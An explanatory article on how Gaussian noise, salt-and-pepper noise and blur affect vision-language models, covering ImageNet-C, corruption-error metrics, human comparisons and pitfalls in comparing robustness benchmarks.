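# Image noise and blur in vision-language models, and what they show about shortcut learning

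## How a vision-language model takes in an image, and what noise and blur do to the pixels

A vision-language model, also commonly called a multimodal language model, is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph of a shop front and ask when the shop closes, or a scanned chart and ask which year had the highest sales. The chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work this way.

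Vision-language models often receive poor images. A phone camera adds grain in dim light, a lens is out of focus, or a faulty sensor scatters stray dots. Researchers simulate these faults by computer and count how many answers go wrong. They call the simulated faults corruptions, which are changes to an image's pixels made without regard to the model being tested. Image classifiers, which only label a picture, have had a standard corruption test, ImageNet-C, since 2019. Research on corruptions in vision-language models is newer, and it comes with the argument that if a minor corruption causes a large loss of accuracy, the model must have relied on a shortcut, a rule that works on familiar data and fails elsewhere. Judging that argument requires knowing what the model receives and exactly how the corruption has changed it.

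### From the image file to the answer

Suppose a vision-language model is given a colour photograph of 896 by 896 pixels and a question about it. Each of the photograph's 802,816 pixels has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Papers on image corruption usually divide these numbers by 255, so that 0 stands for black and 1 for full brightness.

The software may first change the image's size. According to Anthropic's *Vision* documentation page, a 3840 by 2160 pixel image shrinks to 2576 by 1449 for Claude 4.7 and later models, and to 1456 by 819 for other Claude models. OpenAI lets customers choose the detail setting. GPT-6 Astra receives a 2048 by 2048 image at 1600 by 1600 on the "high" setting and at full size on the default setting. Other systems preserve a large image's size by cutting it into tiles. InternVL3 and MiniCPM-V do this because their encoders accept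 only one fixed input size, according to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). The choice between resizing and tiling affects how much detail reaches the model. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model on increasingly large images. The amount of visual input grew substantially in the Qwen family, which resizes images, but changed little in the InternVL family, which tiles them.

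The example photograph is small enough to pass unchanged, and the software cuts it into square patches. In Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL, two Chinese models with downloadable weights, each patch measures 14 by 14 pixels, according to *VTCBench* (2025). The photograph becomes a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096. Each patch contains 196 pixels, or 588 numbers, with three colour values per pixel.

The vision encoder then turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its features. Its first step multiplies the patch's 588 numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results, once for each feature. Later layers mix information between patches, so the final features of a patch on a dog's ear also depend on the rest of the dog. Developers rarely train an encoder from scratch. The Qwen Team started with SigLIP-2, an encoder that had already learned to match pictures with captions, and trained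 it further on images of many sizes (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

A language model cannot use the encoder's features directly. Its usual input is tokens, which are words and pieces of words, each represented as a long list of numbers. A small network called the connector converts the features into this form. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual connectors, the simplest of which is a single layer of weighted sums. In Qwen3-VL, a two-layer network also merges every 2 by 2 block of features into one visual token. Merging this way reduces the example's 4,096 patches to 1,024 visual tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Qwen3-VL uses 16-pixel patches, so it produces 784 visual tokens for the same image.

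The language model then receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the question as one sequence, and produces its answer token by token. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole chain in one line:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer. E is the encoder, P the connector and f the language model. The term emb(q) is the question as tokens, and the square brackets join the two sequences end to end. In the system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (trained weights), the connector 50 million and the language model 743 billion, so less than 0.1% of the parameters process the image directly. The language model depends on what E and P pass on about the image, but it still receives the question intact when the image is corrupted.

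Some designs add extra connections between the encoder and the language model. Qwen3-VL, for example, also sends features from three levels of its encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Those features are still computed from the same pixels.

### Noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random error to every pixel value:

x′ = clip(x + σz, 0, 1)

In this formula, x is the original value, and z is a fresh draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The strength σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise on the 0 to 1 scale. Clipping sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, because the file cannot store values outside that range. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, points out that cameras produce similar noise in low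 light.

Noise with σ = 0.10 changes single pixels a lot but hardly changes the average brightness of a patch. The typical error in a pixel is 0.10 × 255, or about 25 grey levels, and one pixel in twenty moves by more than 50, so the grain is easy to see. In one colour channel of a mid-grey patch of 14 by 14 pixels, some of the 196 errors are positive and some negative, so they mostly cancel in the average. The standard deviation of the average is σ/√196 = 0.10/14, or about 0.007, which is less than two grey levels.

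The encoder computes many weighted sums besides the average, and the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose a feature responds to fine vertical stripes, with weights of +1/196 and −1/196 on alternating columns. Noise of σ = 0.10 also disturbs this sum by 0.007, because flipping the sign of a random error doesn't change its spread. The size of the true signal does differ. Brightness commonly varies by 0.2 or more between one part of a photograph and another, so a disturbance of 0.007 is negligible. Brightness across the weave of a shirt may vary by only 0.01, so the noise is nearly as large as the signal.

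Near the ends of the brightness scale, clipping prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling out. On a pure white page, it removes the positive errors and leaves the negative ones, so at σ = 0.10 the average brightness drops by about 0.04, or ten levels. Scanned documents and charts, which are mostly white, therefore turn slightly grey as well as grainy. Lee and colleagues go as far as σ = 1.0, an extreme setting at which clipping puts about 62 percent of the values in a mid-grey area at exactly 0 or 1.

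Salt-and-pepper noise sets each pixel in a random fraction p of the image to 0 or 1 with equal probability and leaves the rest unchanged. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* classifies it as "value assignment", since the new value doesn't depend on the old one, and lists defective camera sensors as a cause. With p = 0.04, about 8 of the 196 pixels in a patch change.

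On a mid-grey patch, each of those 8 pixels is wrong by 0.5. The mean squared error is 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.01, and its square root is 0.10, the same as for Gaussian noise at σ = 0.10. The patch average also varies by the same 0.007. The two corruptions are equally strong by these measures, but Gaussian noise changes practically every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise leaves 188 unchanged. The match holds only for mid-grey. On a black patch, half of the chosen pixels are set to black and so do not change, the others are wrong by 1, and the root-mean-square error rises to 0.14.

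ImageNet-C uses impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise in which the red, green and blue values change separately, producing brightly coloured dots. If 4 percent of the values in each colour change, about 11 percent of the pixels have at least one wrong value, so the same p spots more of the picture than it would if all three values changed together.

### Blur and spatial frequency

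Gaussian blur contains no randomness. It replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that fall off in the shape of a bell:

x′(i, j) = Σ K(u, v) · x(i − u, j − v), where K(u, v) is proportional to exp(−(u² + v²) / 2s²)

The sum runs over the offsets u and v to neighbouring pixels, and the weights K add up to 1. Mathematicians call the operation a convolution and K its kernel. The strength is s, the standard deviation of the bell in pixels. (It has nothing to do with the σ of the noise, though many papers use that letter for both.)

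A blur leaves a uniform area unchanged, because the average of equal values is the same value. Its effect elsewhere depends on spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness alternates across an image. Stripes that go from light to dark and back within 4 pixels have a high spatial frequency, a quarter of a cycle per pixel, and 224 such cycles would fit across the 896-pixel photograph. Stripes with a 32-pixel cycle have a low spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of smooth stripes of different widths, directions and strengths, so a blur's effect on an image follows from its effect on each stripe width. A Gaussian kernel preserves the position and direction of stripes with a cycle of L pixels and multiplies their contrast by exp(−2π²s²/L²).

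With s = 1.5 and L = 4 the factor is 0.06, so 6 percent of the contrast remains. At L = 32 it is 0.96. Two further strengths show how quickly this changes:

| Contrast that remains | 4 pixels per cycle | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 73% | 93% | 98% | 99.5% |
| s = 1.5 | 6% | 50% | 84% | 96% |
| s = 2.5 | under 0.1% | 15% | 62% | 89% |

A capital E, for example, has three horizontal bars with two gaps between them. If the letter is 10 pixels tall, each bar and gap is 2 pixels, so the pattern repeats every 4 pixels and a blur of 1.5 pixels nearly merges the bars. If the letter is 80 pixels tall, the pattern repeats every 32 pixels and the bars stay distinct under the same blur. Sharpening can't always restore the small letter, because the file stores only whole levels. At the small letter's spacing, the blur shrinks faint stripes that rise and fall 5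 levels around their background to a third of a level, and rounding then removes them.

Independent pixel errors are equally strong at all spatial frequencies, whereas an ordinary photograph has most of its contrast at low frequencies, in large areas of light and shade. Noise therefore shows up mainly as fine detail that was never in the scene, while blur removes real detail. Either could cause trouble for a model, but they need opposite remedies. Averaging neighbouring pixels suppresses noise but makes a blurred picture worse.

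Researchers use the strengths in these examples. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which tests vision-language models under 49 kinds of image change, sets Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 for low, middle and high severity. The corresponding values are p = 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 for salt-and-pepper noise, and a "radius" of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 pixels for Gaussian blur. In Pillow, a widely used image library, "radius" means the standard deviation s.

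These settings alone do not determine how much noise or blur reaches the encoder, because the model resizes the image afterwards. Lee and colleagues, for example, add noise to the original image, round the result to whole pixel levels, and then give it to the model. Suppose the software shrinks a 3840 by 2160 pixel image to 1456 by 819, a factor of 2.6. If it averages the pixels it merges, noise of σ = 0.10 falls to about 0.04, and a blur of 1.5 pixels falls to about 0.6. In that case, the same settings corrupt the large image much less than a small one that needs no resizing.

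The same tests include other kinds of noise and blur. Shot noise occurs because light arrives as discrete photons, and speckle noise adds an error proportional to the pixel's brightness. Defocus blur averages over a disc to imitate an out-of-focus lens, and motion blur averages along a line. Glass blur imitates frosted glass. Unlike the other blurs, it also swaps nearby pixels at random, so edges become ragged as well as soft, and the stripe formula above does not describe it.

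### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A large literature on adversarial perturbations also makes models fail by changing pixels slightly, and its results are easy to confuse with those on noise. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes to make a particular model answer wrongly. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast average performance under corruption with worst-case performance under adversarial perturbation. For a classifier f, an image x with the right label y, and corruptions c, robustness to corruption is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over the corruptions in proportion to how often they occur. Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy that can result from adding a change δ whose size stays below a fixed limit.

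The striped feature from above shows how much more an attack can do than random noise. Random errors of 0.10 per pixel moved its weighted sum by about 0.007. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.10 and lower every other pixel by the same amount. The changes then add up instead of canceling, and the sum moves by the full 0.10, fourteen times as far. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so for a weighted sum over the whole 896 by 896 photograph it would be a factor of 896. A real encoder is not one weighted sum, but attackers find the harmful direction in much the same way, by calculating how the output responds to each pixel. This is why a change too faint for people to notice can defeat a model that copes well with visible grain. For the same reason, a successful attack reveals little about the effect of ordinary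 noise, which is not chosen to change the output.

### The question sets

To measure how noise and blur affect a model, researchers need images paired with questions whose answers they know. They ask the model the same questions about the clean images and about corrupted copies, then compare its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly.

Studies in this field often use four question sets. MMBench is a broad multiple-choice test of perception and simple reasoning, with questions about, for example, a picture's style or how two objects in it compare. MMMU-Pro is also multiple-choice, with up to ten options per question, and covers university-level subjects from art theory to pharmacy. Saxena and colleagues chose it as the more reasoning-oriented counterpart to MMBench, whose answers depend more on the picture. GQA's questions cover objects in everyday photographs, their properties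 and their relative positions, and a program composed them from detailed descriptions of each scene. TextVQA's questions are about writing in photographs, on signs, packages or book covers, so a model has to read to answer them.

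## ImageNet-C and how robustness to corruption is measured

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. For over a decade, researchers have compared image classifiers by having them sort its 50,000 validation images, which the classifiers have not seen in training, into 1,000 classes such as "toucan" and "suspension bridge". Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by corrupting every validation image in 15 ways, at five levels of severity each. This produced 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, with the same classes.

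### The fifteen corruptions

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, and elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. Some corruptions vary at random, so no two images get the same fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich put Gaussian blur in an extra set of four corruptions, separate from the main 15, along with speckle noise, spatter on the lens and altered colour saturation. They provided the extra set so that researchers could tune their models without using the test corruptions.

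The code released with ImageNet-C sets the standard deviation of Gaussian noise at 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 for severities 1 to 5. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. In its tests CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, got visibly worse from severity 3 under Gaussian noise and from severity 4 under shot noise.

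Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corruptions in the test, and to say so if they did. They allowed cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise. Earlier work that they review supports this request. Vasiljevic and colleagues found in 2016 that fine-tuning networks on one type of blur did not prepare them for other types, and Geirhos and colleagues found in 2017 that training on specific corruptions did not carry over to others. A classifier trained on ImageNet-C's own noise could therefore score well and still fail on new kinds of corruption.

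Commercial systems had the same weakness. Also in 2017, Hosseini and colleagues made Google's image-labeling service, Cloud Vision, fail by adding impulse noise to pictures.

### Corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich did not simply average the error rates. They divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. For a classifier f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

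CE(f, c) = Σ E(f, c, s) / Σ E(AlexNet, c, s)

E(f, c, s) is the share of images that f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet's is 100 by definition.

An mCE is an average of corruption errors, each of which is a model's error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's on the same corruption, so it is not itself an error rate. For example, ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 still used as a reference point, has a corruption error of 80 for Gaussian noise. AlexNet gets 88.6% of those noisy images wrong on average, so ResNet-50 gets 0.80 × 88.6, or about 71%, wrong. For changes in brightness, AlexNet's error is only 56.5%, so ResNet-50's corruption error of 57 means it gets about 32% wrong. Dividing by AlexNet's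 error also gives mistakes more weight on corruptions that AlexNet handles better. Ten extra percentage points of error add 18 to the corruption error for brightness but only 11 for impulse noise, where AlexNet's error is 92.3%.

On clean images, ResNet-50 has an error rate of 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. If corruption multiplied both networks' errors by the same factor, ResNet-50's mCE would also be 55. It is 76.7, so ResNet-50 loses much of its relative advantage on corrupted images.

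To see how far each network falls from its own starting point, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error before dividing:

relative CE(f, c) = Σ [E(f, c, s) − E(f)] / Σ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet)]

Here E(f) is the error on clean images. ResNet-50's mean relative corruption error is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, AlexNet's accuracy drops about 35 points, from 56.5% on clean images to about 21%, and ResNet-50's drops about 37 points, from 76.1% to about 39%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the better scores on ImageNet-C came mostly from better accuracy in general.

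That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. AlexNet loses 63% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 loses 49%, which makes ResNet-50 look clearly more robust. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used this proportional measure in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, which applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to models that handle both pictures and text. Measuring in points favours a weak model, which has less accuracy to lose, while measuring proportionally makes the same loss in points look smaller for a strong model.

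The finding did not hold for every network of the time. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50 with a clean error of 21.0%, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative score of 80.1, so corruption raised its error less than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried running a standard denoising filter on the images before giving them to ResNet-50, but its mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspected that the filter had removed fine detail from images with corruptions other than noise.

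### ImageNet-P and flipped predictions

A classifier can also be unstable under changes too slight to count as damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P (for perturbation), to measure this. It turns each validation image into short sequences of more than 30 frames, in which the picture gradually slides, tilts, brightens or changes in one of seven other ways. The measure is the flip probability, the share of frames at which the classifier's answer changes:

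FP = average over all sequences and frames j of 1[f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁)]

The bracket equals 1 if the answers for neighbouring frames differ and 0 if they agree. Noisy frames do not build on one another, so each is compared with the clean picture instead. Dividing a network's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate. With faint Gaussian noise, AlexNet changed its answer on 23.65% of frames, and ResNet-50 had a flip rate of 59%, so it changed its answer on about 14%. When the scale changed slightly, ResNet-18, a smaller network, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

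Computing the flip probability doesn't require correct labels, because it measures only how consistent a classifier's predictions are. A classifier that gave every image the same label would get a perfect score.

### Scores since 2019

Newer networks have a much lower mCE than ResNet-50's 76.7. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports 42.5 for a network with 57 million parameters and 42.6 for CAFormer-B36, an older design with 99 million. Both were trained on ImageNet. Encoders trained on huge collections of web images do better still. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced an encoder of that name, compares several of them. The researchers froze each encoder and trained only a single layer on top, using clean ImageNet images.

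| Model | Clean error | Clean error relative to AlexNet's | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 55% | 76.7 |
| EVA-CLIP | 12.1% | 28% | 33.0 |
| SigLIP-2 | 10.9% | 25% | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 12.7% | 29% | 24.1 |
| Perception Encoder | 10.7% | 25% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 11.6% | 27% | 19.6 |

EVA-CLIP, SigLIP-2 and Perception Encoder learned from images paired with text, and the two DINO encoders from images alone. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL builds on SigLIP-2, which is among the weaker of these encoders under corruption despite its low error on clean images.

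DINOv3's mCE is below its clean ratio, whereas ResNet-50's was well above. DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 means that it misclassifies roughly 15% of corrupted images, against 11.6% of clean ones. That is a loss of about four points, compared with 37 for ResNet-50. By Hendrycks and Dietterich's standard, robustness itself has improved greatly.

Several things changed at once, though. DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters. DINOv3 and the models compared with it used images of 448 or 512 pixels a side, while 224 was usual for ResNet-50. Web images also include many noisy and blurred ones.

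Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that training on web images undermines ImageNet-C, which was meant to test classifiers on kinds of damage absent from their training data. They searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images on which many encoders were trained, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar damage. They then built a new test, LAION-C, from six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. By a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, LAION-C was further from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C was (about 40). Models with nearly equal scores on a simplified ImageNet-C also had widely different scores on LAION-C.

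The search is convincing evidence that such images are in the training data, but the other evidence is weaker. Li and colleagues set the strongest distortions so that either people or a standard model could only guess, so low scores on LAION-C show that its distortions are hard, not that they are unfamiliar. Heavier damage would also increase the measured distance. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on these distortions, which the models had probably never seen in training. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of real progress in handling unexpected images. Familiarity with noise and blur probably explains part of the fall in mCE since 2019, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

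A similar problem arose earlier with training methods. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mintun and colleagues, who found that some methods for making classifiers robust worked well only because they resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Mintun's group made ImageNet-C-bar, an alternative set of ten corruptions, and Kar and colleagues followed in 2022 with ImageNet-3DCC, a set of twelve. Both are still in use. In *Later Is Better* (2026), two small networks averaged about 51% and 49% accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar at severity 5, and about 43% and 42% on ImageNet-3DCC.

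### Vision-language models on ImageNet-C

Researchers can give a vision-language model the same test by giving it the list of classes and asking it to pick one. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) tested several chatbots this way, all now well behind the state of the art. For comparison, they also tested OpenCLIP H, an encoder that picks the class whose name best matches the picture.

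| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4% | 67.0% | 17.4 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 62.5% | 14.7 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 55.7% | 19.1 | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 40.8% | 22.1 | 35% |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5% | 38.9% | 16.6 | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.2% | 34.5% | 14.7 | 30% |

GPT-4o lost slightly less than the specialist encoder by either measure, so answering in words did not make it more fragile. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 lost the same number of points, but the loss was a fifth of GPT-4o's accuracy and nearly a third of Llama's. The choice of measure again determines which of the two is more robust than the other vision-language models.

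The numbers in the accuracy columns are less reliable than they look because they depend on how written answers are assigned to classes. A classifier always outputs one of the 1,000 classes, but a chatbot may give an answer that isn't on the list, such as "footbridge". In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) varied how models answered and how the answers were scored on clean ImageNet images. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 43.4% when it had to choose from the full list and any answer outside the list counted as wrong. It scored 62.0% when it answered freely and software matched its answer to the class name with the nearest meaning. GPT-4o did better with the list, scoring 76.4% when the list was combined with the matching software and 70.9% when it answered freely. The 19-point gap between LLaVA-OneVision's scores is larger than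 most of the losses in the table above.

ImageNet's labels are also a problem, because many photographs show several objects but carry one label, and some labels are wrong. When Kisel and colleagues relabelled the images of 625 classes, GPT-4o gained 6.0 points and PaliGemma 2, another vision-language model, gained 10.8. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, lost 0.1, presumably because it had learned the old labels' faults. Some of the errors counted against vision-language models on ImageNet, clean or corrupted, are therefore disagreements with bad labels.

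Models that answer in words can also decline to answer. *MMDT* (2025), a broad set of safety and reliability tests, found that GPT-4V sometimes refused when the picture was severely distorted. Its accuracy on counting questions was 0% under strong zoom blur. Refusing to count objects in an unreadable picture may well be the best response, but it lowers accuracy as much as a wrong number does.

### Other questions, other images, other scales

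Most tests of vision-language models corrupt the images in question sets such as MMBench rather than ImageNet, so the resulting losses of accuracy are not directly comparable with those on ImageNet. Blind guessing is right 0.1% of the time with ImageNet's 1,000 classes but 25% of the time with four options, and the wording of a question often helps further. Qwen3-VL-30B scores 90.7% on MMBench and still gets about 43% without any image, according to Saxena and colleagues. Destroying every image should therefore lower its score by about 48 points, whereas it would lower ResNet-50's 76% accuracy on ImageNet to nearly zero.

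Scores also depend on which wrong options are offered. Kisel and colleagues found that scores fell by 10 to 15% when they replaced random wrong answers with ones that a classifier tends to confuse with the right one. A blurred dog is much easier to identify when the alternatives are a teapot, a bridge and a violin than when they are three similar breeds.

Which corruptions do the most harm can depend on the task. ResNet-50 misclassified nearly three quarters of the ImageNet-C images with glass blur, more than with any other blur. But when Qiu and colleagues had models match images with captions, glass blur was one of the two least harmful corruptions, and zoom blur was the most harmful.

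The effect of noise or blur also depends on image size. The standard ImageNet-C images are 224 by 224 pixels, and the corruptions are applied at that size. If a dog fills one of these images and also fills a photograph of 896 by 896 pixels, the photograph has sixteen times as many pixels for each part of the dog. Noise of the same σ therefore disturbs the average over an ear only a quarter as much, and a blur of 1.5 pixels spans a quarter as much of the dog's width. Whether a model benefits depends on how its software resizes or tiles the image. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that models that adapt to image size may partly compensate for blur, while encoders with a fixed input size lose fine detail more readily. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, because the models also differ in scale and numerical precision.

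Severity labels also differ between studies. Saxena and colleagues borrowed corruption types from ImageNet-C but set their own strengths. Their "high" level of Gaussian noise, σ = 0.10, lies between the two mildest levels of ImageNet-C, whose harshest level is almost four times as strong.

Hendrycks and Dietterich could rely on researchers to say whether they had trained on the corruptions, but developers of commercial vision-language models rarely disclose their training data. Those data almost certainly include noisy and blurred photographs, whether or not anyone added noise on purpose. A good result therefore shows that the model can handle noise, but it doesn't show that the model has generalised to kinds of images that were absent from its training data, as it did for a classifier trained only on clean ImageNet.

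### Which comparisons are invalid

Accuracy losses on different benchmarks can't be compared directly unless the models are tested on the same images and the same task. Suppose a vision-language model loses 2 points on MMBench under "high" Gaussian noise. ResNet-50 lost 47 points to Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, but this doesn't show that the vision-language model is more than twenty times as robust. ResNet-50's loss is an average over noise of up to σ = 0.38, applied to small images, with 1,000 possible answers and no help from the wording of a question. ResNet-50 might also have lost little if it had faced only faint noise and four unrelated options.

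Saxena and colleagues report an "mCE" of 62.9 for Qwen3-VL-30B, but this number is not comparable with ImageNet-C mCE scores. It covers 49 kinds of image change instead of 15, and the errors in the denominator come from a different reference model, since AlexNet cannot answer questions. Read as an ImageNet-C score, it would put the model level with ResNeXt-101, a design from 2016, and far behind the encoders of 2025.

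Results on ImageNet-C itself can be just as confusing. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a best result of 53.0, which is accuracy at severity 5 alone, so higher is better. Lower is better for mCE, where 53 would be a middling score.

Ramachandran and colleagues' comparison avoids most of these problems because all their models classified ImageNet-C images using the same set of classes. Even so, the change in accuracy from clean to corrupted images is more reliable than the accuracy itself. Wrong labels and poor answer matching affect a model's scores on both sets of images, so much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Less of it cancels if corruption also makes the model refuse more often or name things outside the set of classes.

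## How severe a corruption looks to people and how much it harms models

The argument about shortcuts assumes that the corruption is "minor". This can mean that it changes pixel values only slightly, that viewers barely notice it, or that it doesn't change viewers' answers. A corruption can be minor in one sense and severe in another.

### Three meanings of "minor"

Pixel change is the easiest of the three to compute. A common measure is the root-mean-square error over all pixel values:

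d = √(average of (x′ − x)²)

Gaussian noise of σ = 0.10 gives a d of about 0.10. The strongest darkening in VLM-RobustBench multiplies every value by 0.1, so a mid-grey picture goes from 0.5 to 0.05, which is a d of 0.45. Turning a photograph upside down gives a d of about 0.35 if its brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25 and its top half doesn't resemble its bottom half. By this measure, the noise is by far the smallest change of the three.

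The measure doesn't depend on where the changes are. Suppose the 896 by 896 photograph shows a price tag, and someone turns a 3 into an 8 by changing 100 pixels from white to black. Anyone who reads the tag will now give the wrong price, but d is only √(100/802,816), or about 0.01, which is less than for the faintest Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench.

The size of the change in pixel values is also a poor measure of what viewers notice. Shifting a photograph of gravel two pixels to the left changes most of its values, some by dozens of levels, but nobody would see the difference. People notice darkening at once but can usually still tell what is in the picture.

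Whether people can still answer correctly after a picture is corrupted depends on the question. Inverting the colours of a photograph doesn't change the number of dogs in it, but it does change the right answer to "What colour is the collar?" The argument about shortcuts depends on people still being able to answer, because if they can't, a model's failure may only show that the information is gone. The proper test is to have people answer the same questions about the same corrupted pictures.

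### People's accuracy under noise and blur

The best measurements of human performance come from simple object recognition. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected 82,880 answers in a darkened laboratory. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, then a pattern of noise replaced it to cut short visual processing. Viewers had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Three ImageNet networks of the time, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, sorted distorted pictures into the same categories.

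Five people took part in the noise experiment. The pictures were grey, with contrast reduced to 30%, and each pixel received uniform random noise between −w and w, which has a standard deviation of w/√3. At w = 0.05, the noise is as strong relative to the picture as Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05/(√3 × 0.3), or about 0.10, is in a full-contrast picture. That is the "high" setting in VLM-RobustBench, but only the second mildest of the seven noise levels in this experiment, which went up to w = 0.9. The blur experiment, with six people, was similarly demanding, with Gaussian blurs of 1 to 40 pixels on pictures 224 pixels wide. VLM-RobustBench stops at 2.5 pixels.

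People were clearly more accurate than all three networks under both noise and blur. People's mistakes were also spread fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while ResNet-152 labeled almost every picture with strong noise "bottle".

Two earlier studies by Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam found the same gap. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), people outperformed networks under blur and noise, and people and networks made largely different mistakes when the distortion was high. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), people and networks were almost equally accurate on clean pictures. Fine-tuning the networks on distorted pictures brought them close to people at most distortion levels, but people stayed ahead at the highest levels.

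Two kinds of noise can look alike to people but affect a network very differently. Networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on a single distortion outperformed people on that distortion, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance level on uniform noise. Training on eight distortions at once barely helped with a noise that was left out, with accuracy of 11 to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise. The researchers judged the two noises to look alike only by informal comparison, because they did not test people on salt-and-pepper noise.

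*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. By then, the best models matched or beat people on most of the sets, including the one with noise, but people were still better with blurred pictures. Larger training sets helped more than any change of architecture. Even fairly standard networks became much more robust when trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures instead of ImageNet's roughly one million.

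Equal accuracy doesn't mean that people and models find the same pictures difficult. To check this, the study used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If each is right 95% of the time, e is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, so agreement on 92% of pictures gives a κ of only about 0.16. More accurate models also made more human-like errors on blurred pictures, but not on noisy ones, even though the best models had become more accurate than people on those.

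These experiments are only a limited guide to what vision-language models should be able to do. A fifth of a second is much less time than people spend studying a photograph they have a question about. Li and colleagues gave their 19 participants 2.5 seconds per picture, then 2 seconds to choose among 16 classes, and paid bonuses for high scores. Naming a broad category is also easier than reading a price or comparing two objects.

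How severe noise looks also depends on display size. In the 2018 noise experiment, each picture was 256 pixels wide and spanned three degrees of the visual field, or about 85 pixels per degree. People with normal eyesight can distinguish points about a sixtieth of a degree apart, so viewers' eyes blended neighbouring pixels and softened the noise. The same file would look grainier at full-screen size, but a model would receive the same pixel values.

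### How VLM-RobustBench works

VLM-RobustBench applies 49 kinds of change to the pictures in two question sets. Forty-two come in low, middle and high strengths, and seven are either on or off, such as a mirror flip or conversion to grey, for a total of 133 settings (42 × 3 + 7). Each model also answers the questions with clean pictures and with no picture. The wording of the questions and the right answers stay the same throughout.

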